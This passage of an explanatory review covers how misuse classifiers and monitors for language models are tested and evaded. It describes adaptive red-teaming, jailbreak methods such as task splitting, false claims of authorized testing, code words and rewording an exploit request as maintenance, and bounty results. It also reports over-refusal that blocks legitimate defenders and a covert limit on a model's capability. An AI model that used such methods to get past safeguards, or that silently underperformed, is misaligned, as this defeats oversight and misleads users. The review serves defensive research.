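All ten policies either failed to stop attacks or exceeded the cap. The last policy is given the exact function that each request supplies, information no real system would have. When it kept one record for all users, it stopped every attack but refused more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. When it kept a separate record for each visible group, an attacker with new accounts always succeeded. On eleven task families that no defence had trained on, every policy within both limits let at least 99% of attacks through on the first attempt.

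These findings are consistent with the clustering monitor's earlier success, because the monitor could link the attacker's requests only in the first experiment. There, the parts of an attack resembled one another more than they resembled the surrounding traffic, so the monitor could link them by content, even across accounts. In the second experiment, there were at least ten harmless requests for the same function for every request from the attacker, so similar content no longer indicated who was collecting the answers. The adapted monitor still recognized the relevant functions well. It also had less information than the original, which reads the agent's activity as well as the user's requests.

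It is unclear which experiment is closer to real traffic. Sun and colleagues wrote the harmless requests with language models and chose how to group them, because no public data shows how people share answers between accounts. The 1% cap is also a choice. If one request in a thousand were for one of these functions, refusing 22.3% of them would affect about 0.02% of all traffic, a smaller share than Anthropic's classifiers flag now. A provider might accept that for its most dangerous topics if it could list the functions accurately. But the refusals would fall on a small group of people, and in computer security many of them would be defenders.

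### The costs of linking users

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs evidence from outside the requests, or some way to make new identities hard to obtain. They suggest payment, request limits, reputation, and privacy-preserving credentials. A provider could also restrict what an agent may do with the answers without knowing who the user is.

Identity checks would make it harder to open many accounts, but they exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. An attacker may also get past them with stolen or borrowed identities. The favourable case in the theorem has a less obvious drawback, which is that it depends on refusing newcomers. The events company keeps its service, but someone planning a first wedding can't find out the price of a hall. In security work, the same approach would serve established firms and turn away students and independent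 researchers.

A provider must also keep records of requests in order to link them. TwinGate stores two vectors for every request, and the clustering monitor stores suspicious transcripts and shows them to a language model alongside those of other users. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists the questions this raises, including whether users have consented, how long the provider keeps their histories, and who may search them. Even a provider with complete records cannot see what the same person asks another company's model. The paper presents its method as a way to pick out cases for review, not as a finished defence.

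A monitor that compares users can also flag people because of what others have asked. Thirty students working on the same security exercise from separate accounts would send similar, mildly suspicious requests, which is the pattern the clustering monitor is designed to detect. None of these experiments measured how often it would flag such a group.

Pramod and colleagues measured a related kind of false alarm by changing the ending of harmful conversations so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these conversations with most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, and they warn that a monitor is "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". But the users had asked for something harmful, so an operator looking for attackers might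 want some of these flags.

Sending linked cases to human reviewers would spare innocent users an automatic refusal, but a person would then read their conversations. Review also takes time, and an attacker may already have the last part of the task before it is finished.

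## Red teams that adapt to the classifier

Most of the tests described so far used attacks written before the test began, but real attackers can respond to a refusal by trying something else. A red team does the same on the developer's behalf. It is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system to find its weaknesses and revises its attacks based on how the system responds. Recall is usually much lower in this kind of test.

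### Why a fixed test set overstates recall

Suppose a classifier catches every request that uses one of nine disguises and misses every request that uses a tenth. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its recall is 90%. An attacker who tries the disguises in turn finds the tenth within ten tries and uses only that one afterward, so the classifier misses all of the attacker's later requests.

Public attacks are also the ones developers know about. Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on cyber-attack requests in two forms. In the first, they applied a list of publicly known jailbreaks to each request. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new story around each request, and an automatic judge checked that the answering model's response was still harmful. The table shows the results in percent and the share of ordinary long coding requests each system flagged.

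| Classifier | Known jailbreaks missed | New stories missed | Ordinary long requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 10.6 | 33.9 | 0.2 |
| A probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens | 0.8 | 3.9 | 44.0 |

The selected probe's recall fell from about 98% to 58%, even though nobody had revised the stories to evade it. Having a model rewrite each prompt after feedback worked no better than a single attempt. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

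A defence can perform far worse against attackers who adapt to it than its original evaluation suggested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence, a model trained on known attacks, let through 2% of the attacks in a standard test set but 96% after the researchers tuned their attack to it.

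### Automated search and paid testers

In an automated search, a program proposes variants of a prompt, sends them to the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best ones to propose the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran such a search against four filters that detect injected instructions. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three, including Meta's Prompt Guard, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. PIGuard may have resisted better partly because it is strict, as it flagged most harmless encoded text in BELLS-O. The search received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which an ordinary user would not get.

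The other method is to pay people to find attacks. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, at least one participant succeeded in 100% of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This doesn't show that a typical participant is better than the program, but the collective figure is still the relevant one for a developer if one person's method can spread to everyone else.

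Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, applied automated search to content moderation. They started with 5,002 real posts from Chinese websites, covering categories such as gambling, spam and abuse. Each post had got past a platform's filters before users reported it. The researchers sorted the posts into 229 clusters by meaning and then, for each cluster, ran this loop for twelve rounds:

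1. A language model rewrites every post in the cluster using one shared strategy.
2. The moderator under test judges each rewritten post.
3. The rewriting model checks whether the harmful meaning is still recognizable.
4. The same model diagnoses what went wrong and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

A rewrite succeeds only if it passes the moderator and keeps the original post's meaning. Seven leading general-purpose models, acting as moderators, missed 38.4% of the original posts on average, a high rate because every post had already passed one filter. After twelve rounds, 80.3% of the rewrites succeeded. Recall therefore fell from about 62% to at most 20%, which is an upper bound because some of the other rewrites passed the moderator but lost their meaning.

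Jian and colleagues call the 80.3% success rate a conservative estimate, but their check by human annotators only partly supports this. The annotators agreed that 228 of 272 rewrites counted as successes were still harmful. They also found harm in 128 of 166 rewrites that had passed the moderator but that the automatic check had rejected. If those proportions hold for the average, the true success rate is somewhere between 67% and 83%, and recall could be as high as 23%, which would still be a large drop.

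The attacking model affects the result as much as the moderator does. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks succeeded 73.0% of the time when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote them, 39.9% when a smaller Qwen model did, and 12.3% when GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 mostly refused, gave warnings or wrote harmless versions, so a developer who tested only with it would conclude that the moderator was fairly robust. The benchmark has no harmless posts, so it can't measure false alarms. The posts are also meant for human readers, so the results apply more directly to websites than to chatbots, where the model must be able to read the disguised text.

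### What a sound report states

A report on adaptive testing is hard to interpret unless it states:

- what the attackers knew and what feedback they got
- how much effort they made, in people, hours, queries and money
- what rule decided when they stopped
- what counted as a success, and who or what judged it
- the false-positive rate at the threshold the attackers faced

Nasr and colleagues consider attackers who can see the model's full internals, only its output scores, or only its final answers. They also assume a large computing budget, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. A developer deciding whether to release a product may also want to know how long breaking the defence takes, and a bounty programme with recorded hours is better suited to measuring that.

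A red team that stops at its first breach will report one breach however weak the system is. A developer who keeps extending a test could stop after a month with few or no breaches and report that month's results. Fixing the number of hours or queries beforehand avoids both problems.

Chouldechova and colleagues doubt many published comparisons of attack success rates. They treat each reported rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, so two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and both studies measured them accurately. They liken the common mistake of comparing rates that estimate different things to comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with an old one's three-year rate. Testing more prompts doesn't fix this mistake, just as adding patients wouldn't fix the survival comparison.

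The probe in the last row of Kramár and colleagues' table shows why the false-positive rate belongs on the list. It missed only 3.9% of the new stories, the lowest miss rate in the table, but flagged 44% of ordinary long requests.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers test

Sharma and colleagues published the first large test of this kind in January 2025. Their classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 of 800 applicants to a bounty programme, and 183 took an active part, defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants received a description of the system and ten harmful questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single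 method that got answers to all ten.

A language model judged each answer by comparing it with a list of key facts drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half of what the unguarded model typically scored. None of the 113 reports got passing answers to all ten questions, though nine got them to more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full level of detail, no report got passing answers to more than five.

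That version of the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was too strict to deploy. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks, not a new human red team. The later version refused over 95% of those attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The evidence of robustness against human red teamers and the low false-alarm rate therefore come from two different versions.

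The participants also found weaknesses outside the classifier. The most successful reports mostly exploited the grader. Some rephrased a question until it was nearly innocent, and others produced very long answers that scored points because of their length. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't count it against the classifier, but an attacker could still have exploited the error.

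The researchers also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all reports. If each step of a dangerous ten-step process had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, the chance of getting detailed answers for every step would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. An attacker might fill the gaps from textbooks, or find that a method that worked for one step also works for the next. The researchers call the model illustrative.

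### Judging the question and the answer together

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported that attackers had got past this design by scattering a request through innocent text and by having the model answer in code words. The exchange classifier that replaced it helps with code words and also with scattered requests, because the model often puts the fragments back together as it starts to answer. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so the researchers built cascades that needed less.

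In the final version, the first stage is an activation probe that draws on all the model's layers and gives each token a score z. Training averages this score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm. It then gives the averaged score at position t the weight

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ),

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The weighting deals with a problem in the training data, where each label covers a whole exchange. If a harmful answer opens with two harmless paragraphs, equal weights would teach the probe that those paragraphs were harmful. With these weights, the positions where the probe is most suspicious matter most. The same weights heavily penalize a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless answer, which is appropriate because a single alarm stops the answer.

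The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Combining a probe with a classifier works better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe's errors overlap less with the classifier's. Google's cascade differs from Anthropic's in that the probe alone decides the clearest cases, both harmful and harmless, and a language model judges only the cases in between. In both designs, an exchange that the probe scores as clearly harmless gets no second check. The first stage therefore needs very high recall, which is presumably why Anthropic's probe sends about a hundred times as much traffic to the second stage as the system refuses. Adding stages does not guarantee robustness. In a test of an open-source pipeline of filters, ordinary attacks succeeded 0% of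 the time, while an attack carried out in stages succeeded 71% of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in bounty programmes with eight questions each. They counted a serious breach when a single method got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Serious breaches | Queries | Breaches per 100,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
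|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. Its refusal rate was 0.05% over a month in which it ran on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% reported in 2025 for the older design, but their own rebuilt version of that design refused only 0.073%. On that like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, a much smaller reduction than the one in compute.

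In the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade, no single method got answers to all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result was correct for its participants but misleading about what a better-equipped attacker could do.

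### Thirteen breaches against two

The exchange classifier's breach rate per query was less than half that of the older system, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to breach, each of the 15 breaches would have had a 226,000/921,000 chance, or 24.5%, of falling in the newer system's test. That would give 3.7 breaches on average. The chance of seeing two or fewer is

P(X ≤ 2) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.245^k × 0.755^(15−k), for k = 0, 1, 2

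≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25.

Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least this favourable about one time in four. Only zero breaches would have met the usual 5% standard. The same calculation for the final system, which had one breach to the older system's 13, gives about 15%.

Pooling the three newer systems, which all judge the question and answer together, makes the evidence stronger. Between them they had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older system, a result this favourable would occur about 4–5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the change helped, although nobody planned the pooled comparison in advance.

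The tests also differed in other ways. The older classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt this mattered much. For the last two systems, they raised the top reward, replaced four of the eight questions, and showed testers the old questions and the scoring rules. Those changes probably made testers more effective, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are.

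Their method of counting queries could have the opposite effect. They included only participants whose requests the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier refuses more requests, so it could add more participants and queries to the count and lower the breach rate without being any harder to breach.

### Zero breaches in n tries

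When a test finds no breaches at all, there is a simple rule for how high the true rate could still be. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no success in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n queries produce no universal jailbreak, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 198,000 queries, so the limit is about 1.5 per 100,000.

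That limit is far too low, because the tries were not independent. Testers sent about 114 queries an hour, and many must have been small variations on the same idea. Such variations tend to fail or succeed together, so the number of separate tests is much closer to the number of people or methods than to the number of queries.

None of the 183 active participants in the 2025 test found a universal jailbreak. If each participant counts as one try, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/183, or about 1.6%. So the result is consistent with as many as 16 successes if 1,000 similar people made a similar effort against the same system. This limit assumes that future attackers resemble the participants, so it doesn't cover experts with automated tools, who did succeed against the two-stage cascade.

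Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a result with no breaches should change someone's mind. She builds on the same statistical rule, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalized in 1983. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, and a safer one does so for 1 in 2,000. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the odds that it is the unsafe one are multiplied by only 0.77. Halving the odds would take nearly 1,400 prompts. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 138 prompts would be enough. Large fixed test sets can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but are impractical for very rare ones.

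Adaptive tests can be much more informative per try. Let q₁ be the chance that a whole red-teaming campaign breaks an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it breaks a safe one. A campaign that finds nothing provides

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

bits of evidence that the system is safe. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, the result is 3.17 bits, which cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If both are 0.9, the result is zero, because a red team that usually breaks even safe systems shows nothing about this one on a day when it happens to fail. Kaur chose these values only for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real red team.

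A red team can partly establish q₁ by attacking a system with known weaknesses. Participants in the bounty programme breached the older system 13 times, which shows that they could break something. Without that comparison, one breach in 1,736 hours could mean either a strong classifier or a weak team. Kaur's calculations still require roughly independent trials, and she thinks the most important open question about her results is how adaptive testing scales for rare harms.

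### What a disguise costs the attacker

A disguise can also make the answer worse. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first and 49% with the second. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half.

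The bounty results partly reflect this loss of quality, because a disguise that ruins the answer also lowers its score against the list of key facts. The scoring is imperfect, as the success of very long answers in 2025 showed. It also doesn't necessarily penalize an answer that includes the expected facts but gets something else wrong, and that error could matter a lot to a user without the expertise to notice it.

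Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks and found that newer models lose much less ability when jailbroken, but the loss also depends on the task. Across all their models, performance fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning, and by 12.0% on a biology test that mainly requires recall. Someone who wants a few facts therefore loses less than someone who wants help with a hard problem. Longer and more elaborate disguises reduce performance more.

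A more successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily reduce the model's ability more. *The Jailbreak Tax* found no clear correlation between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much ability the model lost. Zhu and colleagues checked for the same correlation in the automated attack that leaves the question in plain text. They grouped its prefixes by how well they fooled the classifier and found about the same loss of ability in every group. On the strongest model, the attack lowered performance by only 2%. A single run of the search produced 135 prefixes, so blocking one would not stop the attacker. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety arguments for leading models not rely on jailbreaks making the models less capable.

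### How often people choose obfuscation

The bounty participants tried encodings, role-play, split questions and many other methods, but published results include little information on how often they used each one. Giarrusso and colleagues counted the methods used by less experienced attackers. They gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian chat model, and labelled the methods in all 1,364 conversations.

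| Method | Conversations | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Giving the model conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Gradually corrupting the conversation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No particular method | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The students used obfuscation in about a tenth of their conversations, and it had the lowest success rate of the seven families of methods. It succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations, compared with 7 of 110 for simply asking, which is not a clear improvement. Most conversations combined several methods, so the rates don't isolate the effect of any one of them.

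The low rate is weak evidence about obfuscation against a modern, filtered chatbot. Minerva had no separate classifier, so disguising a request to get past one brought no benefit. The 7-billion-parameter model may also have failed to understand some of the disguised requests. The tasks ranged from eliciting harmful information to making the model reveal a hidden word, which has little to do with misuse. Students with two hours and no cash reward may have preferred role-play because it is easier to think of.

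Giarrusso and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognized 65.9% of them, and 78.0% when its instructions included a description of the known methods. The students had adapted their attacks to Minerva, so these figures probably overstate what GPT-5 would catch if attackers adapted to it. The longer instructions may also have made GPT-5 more likely to flag innocent conversations, which the test did not include.

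## What deployed systems show

Researchers running a benchmark or red-team test know which requests are harmful, so they can measure recall. A company running a live service can count the misuse it caught but not the misuse it missed, so recall can't be calculated from its incident reports. The reports can still show that a disguise worked on a real system, and live services provide the best evidence of how much filters interfere with ordinary work.

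### Counting the misuse that operators caught

In 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. The study does not measure what share of the accounts breaking those rules the company caught. The 832 accounts would be 92% of the total if 900 accounts broke the rules in that period, but 9% if 9,000 did.

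Such a sample may also misrepresent what attackers do. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of the banned accounts used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The share may be this large because attackers want such tools most often, or because Anthropic's safeguards detect this use most easily. An attacker who avoided detection by splitting a job so that no request mentioned malware would not be in the sample.

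An operator could estimate how much misuse its filters miss by sampling twice, as ecologists do to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose the filters flag 600 accounts, and investigators working separately find 300, of which the filters had flagged 200. The filters then caught about two-thirds of the misuse, which implies about 900 accounts in all. The estimate holds only if the investigators' findings don't depend on the filters' alerts. Investigators who start from alerts will mostly find accounts that the filters already flagged, which makes recall look higher than it is. Both counts would also miss any account disguised well enough to fool the filters and the investigators.

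### Split tasks and false purposes

The best-known case of task splitting by real attackers comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had split its work into smaller, innocent-looking requests and had claimed to be doing authorized security tests. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group tried to get into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation on its own.

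Splitting the task hid its overall goal, and the false identity explained whatever still looked like hacking. Safeguards that judged one request at a time evidently failed, since Claude did most of the work. Monitoring activity across the service succeeded, at least in this case. The Indian Express reports that experts consider such monitoring limited because companies have to track a huge volume of activity and are wary of barring legitimate users.

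The false claim of permission worked even though Campbell and colleagues found that such claims made models from 2024 more likely to refuse. Both findings can hold because an average refusal rate covers every attempt, while an attacker drops the wordings that fail and keeps the ones that work. A similar pretext still worked in spring 2026, when researchers at the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a network by saying that they were testing its defences. The loophole was still open weeks after LayerX reported it to Anthropic. Closing it could also stop companies from using Claude to test their own networks.

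Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Reuters reported that AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the operations, and that people often only oversaw it. This may help defenders a little, because a monitor can examine the actions an agent takes to break into a network as well as the requests. After the study of 832 accounts, Anthropic extended its activation probes to cover the kinds of behaviour that had marked the most dangerous users.

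Documented attacks that relied on encodings or language switching are much scarcer, probably in part because attackers seldom need these methods. A plausible cover story is easy to write and leaves the model nothing to decode, and even the students who attacked Minerva used obfuscation in only about a tenth of their conversations. But an encoding that the filter can't read triggers no alert, so the most successful disguises are the least likely to be reported. Companies may also leave out details that would help imitators. The scarcity is therefore weak evidence that these disguises are rare, and no evidence that filters catch them.

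### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organizations for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that block most help with hacking. Anthropic said testers inside and outside the company had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

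Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic shared it with her, and explained it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a request worded as a security review of this code, but accepted one worded as ordinary maintenance. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

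On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown calls this use of export controls unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

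In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The worry had a basis, since Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and it had held an earlier Mythos model back from wide release. If the classifiers are the main thing keeping that ability from the public, it is alarming that someone can bypass them just by rewording a request.

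A June executive order had called for a voluntary review of new models, and some officials also thought Anthropic should have waited until the reviewing body existed, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own "evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026).

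Anthropic replied that the bypass had given users nothing new. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

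Moussouris went further and argued that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard. Defenders need a model that can repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm that it works. In her view, the researchers had made defensive requests and received defensive answers, and removing the model's ability to give such answers would make it worse at defence. In an interview reported by Kahn (2026), she accepted that the technique was easy but said Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though by Moussouris's account the colleagues who signed with her had not read the paper.

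Moussouris is right about what defenders need, but the result was still a bypass of the classifier. Fable 5 refused to help with the code under one wording and helped under another, and in one case it provided exploit code, which Anthropic says it tries to block. The bypass probably did little harm, because other models gave the same results. But the Amazon researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, so Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether the same wording would have gotten Fable 5 to find harder flaws that other models miss, which was the outcome the government had most reason to fear.

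The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that government testers consider both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. The 99% figure is recall on one known technique. In its announcement, Anthropic does not give the number of attempts or say whether the testers revised their wording to get past the new classifier. Classifiers usually do much worse when attackers do that.

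The announcement says that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. That supports Moussouris's claim that blocking the technique would hurt defenders. In July, Moussouris wrote that the safeguards were still slowing defenders down.

### The cost to legitimate users

After Fable 5 became available again, Anthropic published the rules its cybersecurity classifiers follow. The rules sort requests by how much an answer would help attackers compared with defenders.

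| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks on a client's network, exploits, flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
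| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing malware | Allow |

Security professionals do the work in the second row every day. Anthropic blocks it because it can't tell from the request who is asking or with whose permission, and it plans to keep doing so until it can better limit access to people it trusts. Much of the third row is in the safety margin, so Anthropic is knowingly refusing work it considers mostly defensive. The Amazon technique doesn't fit neatly into one row, since repairing known flaws is benign and writing exploits is not.

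The rules also treat obfuscated code differently depending on what the user wants done with it. They prohibit obfuscating a program so that antivirus software misses it, but they class taking apart someone else's obfuscated malware as benign. A filter that blocked all obfuscated code would also block the analysts Anthropic wants to help.

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system usually sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. In early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The remaining share, up to 5%, isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's earlier cascade flagged, because a session can include many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more topics. If each request had a 0.5% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of ten-request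 sessions would include at least one block.

Classifiers affect some users much more than the average suggests. A security researcher may trigger one all day, while someone planning a holiday may never do so. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

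Rerouting disrupts an innocent user less than a refusal does, since Opus 4.8 can do most ordinary work. Developers can also have the system retry automatically on another model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that each refusal identifies the classifier responsible. But an attacker learns immediately from the same notice which wording failed. Hiding the intervention would deny attackers that feedback but also mislead everyone else. Anthropic at first secretly limited how well Fable 5 could help with AI research, but dropped the policy within about a day, after researchers accused the company of sabotage (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

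Developers can also reduce false alarms by writing better rules. Before the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology filters, Anthropic asked experts to comment on the rules, described the harmless uses in more detail, and used the revised rules to generate new training data. It then checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. The large drop in rerouted biology questions suggests that much of the earlier over-blocking came from broad rules, not from the classifier's inability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. False alarms on code may be harder to fix this way because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing.

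Vetted access avoids the problem by judging the user instead of the request. Mythos 5 has no cybersecurity classifiers like those that guard Fable 5, and its users are organizations approved by Anthropic and, since June, by the US government. This works for a large company that defends its own network but, like refusing newcomers, excludes students and independent researchers. Anthropic also keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks, some of which may be visible only across many requests. The company admits that this policy has real drawbacks with its customers.

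Outside researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that this programme, unlike Anthropic's earlier bounty programmes, does not pay. They argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find. The Fable 5 dispute supports their argument. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the Amazon finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, and Anthropic says that by June 12 the government had given it only verbal evidence.

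### Rating how serious a bypass is

During the dispute, there was no agreed scale for deciding whether a bypass was a minor nuisance or grounds for withdrawing a model. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It scores jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards from 0 to 3 on four measures, which Tom's Hardware describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

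| Measure | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
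| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two likelihood. Together they produce a final rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Capability gain matters most because it limits how far the other scores can move the final rating. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to help flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals can already buy that service, so the jailbreak gives them little even if it is public and easy to use. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary security practices should deal with the problem.

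The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale, published in July and closely resembling the Forum's, uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, because the draft assumes that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

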